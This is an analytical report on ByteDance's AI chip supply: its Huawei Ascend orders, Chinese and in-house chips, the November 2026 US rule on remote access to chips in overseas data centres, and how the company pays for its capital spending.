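The biggest reported order is for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December 2025, ByteDance was planning to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025). The article, which relays a report from a Chinese chip-industry site, attributes the plan to fast-growing token use and to the loss of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, which had left ByteDance short of computing power. Forty billion yuan is almost half of the December budget for processors.

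Huawei had struggled to sell its previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, to big internet companies. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the newer Ascend 950PR after their tests went well, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026) partly attributes the change to better compatibility with software written for Nvidia's chips.

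Chip orders don't always result in deliveries. In 2024 ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips, but had received only 30% of them when Reuters reported the order, according to Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips*.

Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). ByteDance's 40 billion yuan order alone would be nearly half of that. DeepSeek has reportedly ordered another 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for about $2.56 billion, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026), which would leave less than $4 billion for Huawei's other customers. Unless Huawei beats its forecast, some of these chips will probably arrive after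 2026, or the reported orders are too high.

ByteDance's other main Chinese supplier is Cambricon, though it is less clear how much ByteDance buys from it. Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026) reported that a third supplier, Iluvatar CoreX, was expected to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference, but that the two companies were still in talks. Three days later, Liu (2026) wrote in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar's chips at a favourable price.

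Huatai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimates that Iluvatar's inference chips sell for 12,000 yuan on average. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost 600 million yuan, or 0.3% of a 200 billion yuan budget, but would make up about half of Iluvatar's expected shipments for the year. ByteDance was also considering Baidu's Kunlunxin chips and talking to other small makers. It probably wouldn't bother testing and supporting so many different chips if it could get all the Ascends it wanted.

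### Why Chinese chips are scarce

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. Chinese companies make very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them with slower memory because there isn't enough HBM.

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
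| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM and some smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. Huawei will then depend much more on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT, which are still learning to produce HBM in large amounts.

Manufacturing is another problem. Export controls stop SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes, and Huawei has had to share SMIC's production lines with Cambricon and others, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

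Huawei shrank the two processor dies in the Ascend 950 from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks it did so because smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. Huawei can make more of them, but the 950DT is a third weaker than its predecessor, the 910C, by the US measure, total processing performance. All of Huawei's 2026 output would amount to less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships that year.

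Less advanced chips also tend to use more electricity for the same calculation. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. The extra chips make Huawei's system powerful, but the buyer has to power and cool them all.

Huawei's programming software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so Ascend chips probably achieve less of their theoretical speed in practice. Chinese developers are working on this. On 30 September DeepSeek released a set of programming tools for Ascend that matches the ones it had already published for Nvidia, according to 虎嗅网. The same article cites a Bernstein forecast that Huawei will have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. But the market is short of chips, so Huawei could have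 that share and still not meet its customers' needs.

### Why inference comes first

Inference consists of many separate requests, and a small group of chips handles each one, so a failed chip delays only a few users. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks or months, and one failed chip or slow connection can hold up all the others.

Training also needs more flexible software, because researchers keep changing the model and the code. For inference, engineers can tune a finished model for a new chip and then use that work for months.

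Huawei designed the Ascend 950 for this market. The 950PR is for processing prompts, so Huawei can build it without HBM. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers because its memory is two and a half times as fast.

There is good evidence that Ascend chips now work for inference on a commercial scale. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. DeepSeek has also published production-ready code for Ascend, and one of its tuned operations reached 98.5% of the chip's theoretical maximum while reading prompts, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). That is the best result for a single operation, so a whole service will run less efficiently. Yicai also reports that the brokerage Citic Securities, though optimistic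 about Chinese chips, still sees a performance gap with advanced foreign hardware.

Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive at Seed, recently said that ByteDance had also done all the pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. ByteDance expects the experience to help with larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips.

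This is a real achievement, but a fairly small one by current standards. The main Seed-OSS model, from 2025, has 36 billion parameters, while ByteDance is reportedly now training one with 5 to 10 trillion. ByteDance hasn't said which chips it used, how many there were or how often they failed.

### What 10 billion yuan buys

Suppose ByteDance has 10 billion yuan to spend on either H200s or Ascend 950DTs, including five years of electricity.

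Epoch AI puts the 950DT's arithmetic speed at about half that of Nvidia's H100, which is as fast at arithmetic as the H200. DeepSeek's order implies a price of $16,000 (107,200 yuan) for a 950DT, and the H200's reported price is $20,000 (134,000 yuan), at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and the example assumes the same for the 950DT. Epoch AI's assumptions for an American site are average use at 71% of capacity, 14% extra for cooling and a price of 0.56 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, electricity for each chip costs about 13,900 yuan over five years. The calculation leaves out the rest of the server and the network.

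| Purchase | Cost per chip with electricity, yuan | Chips for 10 billion yuan | Equivalent number of H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 at $20,000 | 147,900 | 67,600 | 67,600 |
| Ascend 950DT at $16,000 | 121,100 | 82,600 | 41,300 |
| The same, with software a fifth less efficient | 121,100 | 82,600 | 33,000 |
| The same, for work limited by memory speed | 121,100 | 82,600 | 68,800 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000, Epoch AI's assumed price | 147,900 | 67,600 | 33,800 |
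| H200 at a Chinese university's purchase price | 451,300 | 22,200 | 22,200 |

In the basic case, Ascend chips give ByteDance 61% as much computing power as H200s for the same money. By the earlier estimate for Doubao's traffic, that is enough for about 18 trillion tokens a day, compared with 29 trillion. The Ascends also use about twice as much electricity for the same work, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. If each 950DT drew 1,400 watts instead of 700, the result would fall only from 41,300 to 37,000.

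The price of the H200 matters far more. If an H200 costs more than roughly $34,000, the Ascend 950DT is the better buy even for pure arithmetic, and the Chinese university paid nearly twice that. ByteDance can't get many H200s at the official price, so Ascends may often be cheaper.

The two chips are about equal at writing answers, which depends on memory speed, even at official prices. Huawei may also have an advantage in reading prompts. Huawei's revenue forecast and Epoch AI's production estimate imply an average price of about $8,000 a chip, so the 950PR is probably much cheaper than the 950DT. If the 950PR costs $8,000, 10 billion yuan buys 148,000 of them, with as much raw computing power as 74,000 H200s. This may explain ByteDance's interest in the 950PR better than pressure from Beijing does.

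### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance is also designing its own chips, which would make it less dependent on outside suppliers and could lower the cost of running Doubao. It began hiring chip staff in 2022, and in 2024 it was working with the American company Broadcom on designs for TSMC to manufacture, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's Loss Is Samsung's Gain* (2026).

ByteDance's main AI chip is code-named SeedChip. ByteDance was talking to Samsung about making it and expected the first samples by the end of March, according to TechNode's *ByteDance said to be developing AI chip* (2026), which relays a February Reuters story. The company planned to produce at least 100,000 chips in 2026 and perhaps 350,000 later, mainly for inference. The talks also covered supplies of memory chips, which ByteDance badly needs. ByteDance said the information about its chip project was inaccurate.

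ByteDance's chip programme is much broader than SeedChip. By the summer, the company had more than 1,000 chip staff, including over 500 on AI chips and about 200 on central processors (CPUs), according to 鲍 in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产*. The other teams design chips for processing video and moving data around a data centre. 鲍 also cites reports that early SeedChips were already in mass production and use, but ByteDance hasn't confirmed this, so SeedChip's status in late 2026 is uncertain.

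The CPU project has a clearer timetable. ByteDance has used an early version since late 2025 and wants to finish the next design by early 2027, with mass production in the second half of that year, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). AI agents give CPUs more to do, because an agent may run a browser, a spreadsheet and several other programs at once. Rising prices are another reason for ByteDance to want its own CPUs. 鲍 reports that the company's current suppliers, Intel and AMD, had raised their prices by 10% to 35% within a few months.

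ByteDance has also looked for outside designs. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance would buy millions of custom chips from the American company Qualcomm to run its AI agent software (as cited in Quartz, 2026). Qualcomm would also help bring a chip that ByteDance had already designed into production. The Qualcomm chips are for inference and stay at the limit of what US export rules allow, according to The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*.

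A month later, sources told Reuters that Qualcomm and ByteDance were still in talks and had signed nothing (Constantin, 2026, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*). One source said the talks involved video processors, with mass production planned by the end of the year. Bloomberg and Reuters may have been describing different chips. Counting "millions" of Qualcomm AI chips as part of ByteDance's supply for 2026 would be unwise.

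In October, ByteDance was also in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from Taiwan's MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). The deal could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom chip business after Google, but the number of chips isn't known.

### The new US rule on chip design

Foreign foundries can make more advanced chips than SMIC, but US rules limit what they may make for Chinese customers. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC-made silicon inside Huawei's Ascend 910C, even though US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

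BIS, the US export-control agency, tried to close this gap with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If a designer isn't on BIS's approved list or temporarily authorised, a foundry or packaging company must presume that its advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the designer says it is for. The company could rebut this if a trusted foundry or packager outside China certified that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H200 has 80 billion.)

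In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* gave designers in places where the most advanced chips need a licence fewer ways to rebut the presumption. The location of a designer's ultimate parent company can also matter, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This is bad news for SeedChip. ByteDance moved its chip unit into Picoheart, a subsidiary registered in Singapore, in September 2025, according to a repost on MEXC. Under the new rule, being registered in Singapore no longer helps much, because the parent company is in Beijing and Singapore is one of five countries that now need a licence for advanced chips. Samsung or TSMC would probably have to treat a ByteDance design as restricted and get a US licence before delivering it, even if the chip's specifications alone would not make it restricted.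 ByteDance's CPU could face the same problem, since the presumption covers advanced logic chips in general.

Designers can still apply for approved status until 31 December 2026, according to BIS (2026), but the agency is unlikely to grant it to a company with a Chinese parent.

Qualcomm and MediaTek were on the approved list that BIS published in 2025. A foundry can therefore judge their chips by the chips' actual capabilities, which makes buying from them safer for ByteDance than ordering chips of its own design. The chip that ByteDance designed and Qualcomm is helping to produce is a harder case, because Qualcomm's help won't remove the presumption if BIS considers ByteDance the designer.

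ByteDance could ask SMIC to make its chips instead. It would then compete with its suppliers Huawei and Cambricon for the same production lines and scarce memory.

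## Computing power outside China and the US remote access rule

ByteDance can use far better chips abroad than at home. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, in servers that a Singapore company, Aolani Cloud, would own. By total processing performance (TPP), the measure the US uses, those chips match about 82,000 H200s, eight times as many as ByteDance had reportedly received in mainland China by August. On the usual reading of US law, nobody needed a licence for this kind of arrangement until November 2026, but the foreign operators now need one.

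### Why ByteDance rents abroad

ByteDance would need data centres abroad even if it could buy any chip it wanted in China, because TikTok needs servers near its users. The app would be slow in São Paulo if it had to fetch every video from Beijing, and many governments don't want a Chinese company to keep their citizens' data in China.

ByteDance rents AI chips abroad because, until November, the United States treated renting a chip very differently from buying one. Since November 2023, companies based in China have needed a US licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries, so ByteDance would need a licence to buy Blackwell chips for a data centre in Finland.

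But BIS concluded in 2009 that a company selling computing power over a network wasn't exporting anything, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let engineers in Beijing use them remotely.

Renting also keeps most of the cost out of ByteDance's capital budget. The Journal put the price of the Aolani hardware at more than $2.5 billion. Buying it would have added about 17 billion yuan to ByteDance's capital spending.

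The rent can be estimated from the cost of running such a site. The 36,000 chips fill 500 racks, which need roughly 85 megawatts, based on the typical American campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the cluster would cost about $0.7 billion (5 billion yuan) a year, before any profit for Aolani. If the billions of dollars ByteDance reportedly spends on overseas leasing are an annual sum, they would cover at least two or three clusters of this size.

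### The sites and the sums announced for them

The Aolani cluster is for AI, but the biggest projects announced abroad are TikTok data centres, which presumably also hold a lot of ordinary servers and storage. TikTok itself announced most of the sums in the table. Malaysia's trade minister gave the figure for Malaysia, and the $25 billion for Thailand is more recent than TikTok's own figure.

| Place | Announced | Sum | Timing or state | Do AI chips now need a country licence? |
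|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Norway and Finland | 2023, with Finland added in 2025 | €12 billion, including €1 billion in Finland | Spread over ten years; Irish and Norwegian sites in use | No |
| Malaysia | June 2024 | 11.5 billion ringgit (about $2.4 billion) | Includes expansion of a site in Johor | Yes |
| Thailand | February 2025 | $8.8 billion, later $25 billion | First sum spread over five years | Yes |
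| Brazil | December 2025 | More than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) | Opening planned for 2027 | Yes |

Adding these totals to the 2026 budget would be a mistake. Brazil and Thailand alone come to $63 billion, nearly as much as the $70 billion ByteDance was discussing for the entire group. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $6.3 billion a year, and spending on a new site usually starts slowly because the servers go in last. The European programme averages €1.2 billion a year.

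Some of the money may never appear in ByteDance's capital spending. In Norway, for example, the operator Green Mountain built the data centre and leases it to TikTok. In Malaysia, ByteDance is also a customer of Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the private-equity firm Bain Capital.

### What the rule requires

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice. BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

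The main control now requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China. The rule also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The location of the ultimate parent counts, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. It can't avoid the rule by renting through a middleman either, because the Bureau of Industry and Security included indirect access.

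"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An operator has to add up the computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole.

*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which mostly retells a Bloomberg story, reports that BIS presumes an exporter knows about the prohibited use if a foreign data centre won't or can't disclose who owns it. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rule by not asking. American chips also remain under US control when they are installed in a foreign-made server.

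The rule also applies when an operator's customers change. An operator in Finland might buy chips for European customers and rent them to ByteDance two years later. It would need a licence once ByteDance's share passed the threshold, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Operators that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence; applying by then isn't enough. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Read literally, this wording would let an operator keep ByteDance as a customer if it gave up buying American chips, but a cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips would soon struggle to find other customers.

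The second control now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

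The two controls overlap, and a few cases show how they apply to new chips that ByteDance would use for AI models above the threshold.

| Who owns the chips, and where | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of ByteDance? |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean cloud company, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American cloud company, in Malaysia | No, if the supplier files reports | Yes |
| Finnish cloud company, in Finland | No | Yes |
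| ByteDance, in Finland | No | Yes, since November 2023 |

BIS says it will judge applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, so the rule isn't a formal ban. Its practical effect depends largely on how often BIS approves these applications, and BIS does not seem to have announced any decisions involving ByteDance by early December.

The rule may not cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS says it is aimed at overseas data centres. An American cloud company that buys chips and installs them in Virginia exports nothing, so ByteDance might still be able to rent computing power there, although other US laws or the cloud company's own caution could be obstacles.

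### How many chips reach the threshold

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre exceeds the 12 million limit with its 760th chip. Those 760 chips would fill 95 standard eight-chip servers and cost about $15 million at the reported price of $20,000 each.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to reach the limit. They come in racks of 72, so it takes five racks to cross it. The next table compares the limit with the Aolani cluster and with two deals whose size can only be guessed from their price. The guess for the loan assumes that all the money is spent on racks at $4 million each, and the guess for the Microsoft deal assumes five years' rent at cost.

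| Computing power | B200 chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racks | 288 | 10.4 million | 0.9 |
| Five racks | 360 | 13 million | 1.1 |
| $500 million Microsoft deal, if it is a five-year rental | About 5,000 | About 180 million | 15 |
| $480 million loan to Aolani | About 8,600 | About 310 million | 26 |
| Reported Aolani cluster | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The assumptions behind the two deals could be off several-fold and the result would be the same, because any contract large enough to matter to ByteDance is far above the threshold.

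With 760 H200s, a company could still process about 330 billion tokens a day, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for Doubao. That is less than 0.2% of Doubao's total in June. The company could also train a small model. If ByteDance's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS was trained on 12 trillion tokens, its final training run would take a little over four months on these chips.

The final training run of the 10-trillion-parameter model that ByteDance is reportedly working on would take almost 13 years on 760 H200s, using the earlier guesses about its size. The Aolani cluster could do it in about six weeks.

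The threshold restricts training much more than inference. ByteDance might be able to run inference across many unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold, though it would need more than 100 of them to replace the Aolani cluster. It couldn't use them for one big training run, because connecting them would make them count as one.

### What the exemption for recommendations covers

Operators don't need the new licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that these don't pose the same threat to national security. This exemption is valuable to ByteDance because TikTok's video feed is one of the largest recommendation systems in the world. An operator in Norway could presumably install thousands of Blackwell chips to run the feed without applying to BIS for a licence.

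The US government's position is slightly odd. Congress passed the 2024 TikTok law partly out of fear that China could use the app's algorithm to influence Americans. The chip rule addresses a different danger, that Chinese companies will use American chips to build models that help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The exemption doesn't cover training Seed's language models abroad or running Doubao models for foreign customers. It also doesn't help with Seedance, where almost half of the business is abroad. If ByteDance serves those customers from rented Nvidia chips abroad, the chips' operators will need licences to continue on a large scale.

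Advertising is less clear. A model that predicts which advert someone will click does much the same job as one that predicts which video they'll watch, but BIS's examples don't mention adverts. TikTok also needs content moderation and translation, which look even less like recommendation.

ByteDance also has a practical problem, because the same chips can run a recommendation system in the evening and train a language model overnight. An operator relying on the exemption would have to find out what its tenant was doing with the chips and be ready to prove it. Recommendation models are also getting bigger and more like language models, which will make the two uses harder to tell apart. Morrison Foerster also highlights uncertainty about how the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

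BIS applied the exemption to the control on serving Chinese companies, not to the country licences. A Malaysian company that wants new Blackwell chips for TikTok's feed would still need a licence to bring them into Malaysia. Bringing them into Thailand or Brazil, where TikTok has its two largest announced projects, would also require a licence. This makes the Nordic sites more attractive for recommendation work than they were in October.

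### Lenders, Nvidia and ByteDance's contracts

Banks reacted before any operator had to stop serving ByteDance. On 18 November, The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026) reported that lenders had paused a loan to Aolani for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use remotely. According to Faisal, the Singaporean bank DBS was leading the loan and five lenders were discussing pulling out.

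By 25 November, Bloomberg had counted four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Bridge Data Centres is seeking the largest, $6.6 billion, for its Malaysian sites. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. A bank also decided not to take part in a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data centre serves Alibaba.

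Bridge has other customers, and nobody has reported a cancelled loan, so the $7.8 billion doesn't measure ByteDance's losses. But bankers in Singapore expect loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. Operators there borrow heavily to buy chips before any tenant pays rent, so they may be unable to expand for ByteDance even if BIS grants them licences. Loans to data-centre companies in Asia-Pacific had grown from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent there.

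In November, Nvidia also pressed its cloud customers to limit their Chinese business. They have good reason to comply, because Nvidia decides who gets its scarcest chips first. Such a demand could restrict more business than the rule does, since Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer for commercial reasons without proving that anyone crossed a threshold.

ByteDance is reportedly in talks with Microsoft over a $500 million server deal. Microsoft is American, so it doesn't need the new country licence to bring chips into Malaysia, and it can borrow easily. But it would still need BIS's approval to put new chips into a foreign data centre for ByteDance's AI models. If Microsoft goes ahead, ByteDance may start to replace small Asian providers with large American ones that are better able to handle the paperwork.

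Little of this can change ByteDance's spending in 2026, because the rule came into force six weeks before the end of the year and existing services can continue until mid-February. The effect on 2027 could be large, and the rule might even raise ByteDance's reported capital expenditure. If the company gives up a rented cluster in Malaysia and buys Huawei chips for use in China instead, it would replace an operating cost with a capital one, which would increase its budget even though its computing would be worse.

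### The arguments over the rule

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS argues that Chinese companies shouldn't be able to get around the limits on shipping chips by using the same chips over the internet. (Under an executive order, US government documents now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the CCP said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

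Restricting chip exports to China does little to slow model training if companies there can use the chips remotely. While the Bureau of Industry and Security was limiting H200 exports to China, ByteDance was reportedly arranging to use much stronger Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

The case for country licences is separate because it concerns the physical diversion of chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. A licence requirement lets BIS ask about the buyer before the chips leave the factory. The Commerce Department has also threatened host countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further export controls. Malaysia had already begun to require permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025.

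Operators can reasonably complain about the timing. They bought chips and signed long contracts while BIS's published opinions allowed them to sell computing to Chinese customers, and they now have 90 days to get permission for what they were already doing. The rule also contains claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. If BIS thinks some of the arrangements were illegal, an operator that applies for a licence could draw attention to its own.

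BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." That doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS's staff have the most experience with the technical details, and companies now want answers on points including the threshold and linked sites. An ordinary proposed rule would have let companies comment before it took effect.

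Uncertainty about the rule also hurts projects it wasn't aimed at. More than a dozen bankers told Bloomberg that their teams were waiting to learn how the curbs would affect borrowers. Analysts at the credit-rating agency S&P wrote that lenders and operators would probably stay cautious even if Washington reversed the rule the next day. So Malaysia may lose some data centres that would have had no Chinese customers.

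A deeper objection is that the United States can control rented chips more easily than exported ones. An operator can cut off a tenant in minutes, but the US government can't switch off an H200 in Beijing. On this view, letting ByteDance rent under supervision would be better than pushing it towards Huawei, whose chips the United States can't monitor. Renting would also keep ByteDance paying for American technology.

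This argument is good for inference, where a customer needs the chips every day and would notice at once if it lost them, but much weaker for training. Once ByteDance has trained a model in Malaysia, it can copy the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to China and run the model on other chips. Cutting off access afterwards won't undo the training. The United States isn't planning to control the weights either. The same rule removes an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration created and nobody enforced.

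A rule based on this reasoning would be strict about large training clusters and looser about inference. The 12 million threshold only partly does this, because it applies to both and is too low for any large chatbot or video service. BIS could still distinguish between the two when it decides on individual licences.

China's Commerce Ministry objected within a day, warning on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But Beijing's interests are mixed, because its officials have spent the year steering ByteDance and other companies towards Chinese chips, and losing access to Blackwells in Malaysia would push those companies the same way.

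## How ByteDance pays for it

ByteDance's earnings from videos, adverts and shopping easily cover the original 160 billion yuan budget. By May 2026 it was discussing spending $70 billion, more than it earns in a year. In September it signed a $29.6 billion bank loan, its largest so far.

### What ByteDance earns

Reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit conflict. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) gave a figure of roughly $50 billion and put earnings for the first three quarters at about $40 billion. The Information's figure is $42 billion. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, reported a fall of more than 70%, which would leave only about $9 billion, down from $33 billion in 2024.

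The $9 billion is probably a poor guide to ByteDance's cash. Li Liang, the Douyin vice-president who disputed the story, attributed most of the fall in profit to preference shares and options, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). Li said that profit grew excluding them, The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* reports.

Under international accounting rules, a private company often has to count its investors' preference shares as debt. If the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and the company records the increase as a loss even though no money has left it. A rise in ByteDance's valuation can therefore sharply reduce its reported profit.

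Staff share schemes can require cash, though. ByteDance gives some AI staff virtual shares in the Doubao business and recently began buying them back at $13.08 each, up from a grant price of $10, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026).

The $50 billion and the $42 billion are also hard to reconcile. The Information reported that the $20 billion profit for the first half of 2026 was down by a single-digit percentage, so ByteDance must have earned $20–22 billion in the first half of 2025. If Bloomberg's $40 billion for the first three quarters of 2025 used the same definition of profit, ByteDance earned $18–20 billion in the third quarter alone, almost as much as in the first two combined. More likely, the sources define profit differently. The $42 billion is consistent with The Information's half-year figures, so it is the better one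 to compare with 2026.

ByteDance's net margin (net profit as a share of revenue) fell from 26% in 2023 to 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网. At the 2023 margin, ByteDance would have earned $31 billion in those six months instead of $20 billion. The $11 billion difference is almost half of the 160 billion yuan budget.

Most reports put this down to AI. Li also mentioned slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce, which has nothing to do with chips.

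### Cash now, profit later

Because of depreciation, most of the effect of ByteDance's 2026 spending on its profit will come later. Suppose it spends $70 billion in 2026, with $42 billion going on servers that last five years and $28 billion on buildings that last twenty. The yearly charge is:

$42 billion ÷ 5 + $28 billion ÷ 20 = $8.4 billion + $1.4 billion = $9.8 billion

ByteDance spends $70 billion in cash, and a full year's pre-tax profit falls by $9.8 billion. The size of that fall depends mostly on how long the servers last.

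| Servers last | Yearly depreciation | Share of $42 billion profit | Share of $50 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $15.4 billion | 37% | 31% |
| 4 years | $11.9 billion | 28% | 24% |
| 5 years | $9.8 billion | 23% | 20% |
| 6 years | $8.4 billion | 20% | 17% |

A company chooses these lifetimes, within limits that its auditors accept. If ByteDance assumed its servers would last six years instead of five, its reported profit would rise by $1.4 billion a year, but its bank balance wouldn't change.

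ByteDance could probably absorb the depreciation from one year's spending, but each further year of spending adds another charge. If it spent $70 billion every year, depreciation would reach $49 billion in the fifth year, more than its 2025 profit. Its income would have to grow a great deal to keep profit from falling.

Very little of this had appeared in the accounts by mid-2026. With the same split and lifetimes, every $100 of capital spending adds $14 a year to depreciation. If ByteDance's purchases matched the reported 80 billion yuan for 2024, 150 billion for 2025 and 200 billion for 2026, and were spread evenly through each year, depreciation on them would have been about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Only $0.5 billion of the later figure would have come from equipment bought in 2026.

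That $1.6 billion increase is much too small to explain the lower margin. Revenue grew by about 30%, so at an unchanged margin profit would have risen to $26–29 billion, $6–9 billion more than ByteDance earned. Depreciation accounts for at most a quarter of that gap. The rest must come from costs that are deducted from profit immediately, such as rent for overseas data centres, electricity and researchers' pay, or from lower sales margins in shopping. Profit will probably come under more pressure in 2027, when ByteDance records a full year's depreciation on its 2026 purchases.

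### How much outside money it needs

ByteDance doesn't publish its cash flow, but it can be roughly estimated. Doubling the first-half profit gives $40 billion. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, so adding it back, at about $7 billion for 2026 on the assumptions above, gives about $47 billion a year to spend.

| Capital spending | In dollars | Left over or missing |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, 160 billion yuan | $24 billion | $23 billion left over |
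| Raised plan, 200 billion yuan | $30 billion | $17 billion left over |
| Upper limit under discussion for 2026 | $70 billion | $23 billion missing |
| Possible figure for 2027, if income stays the same | $100 billion | $53 billion missing |

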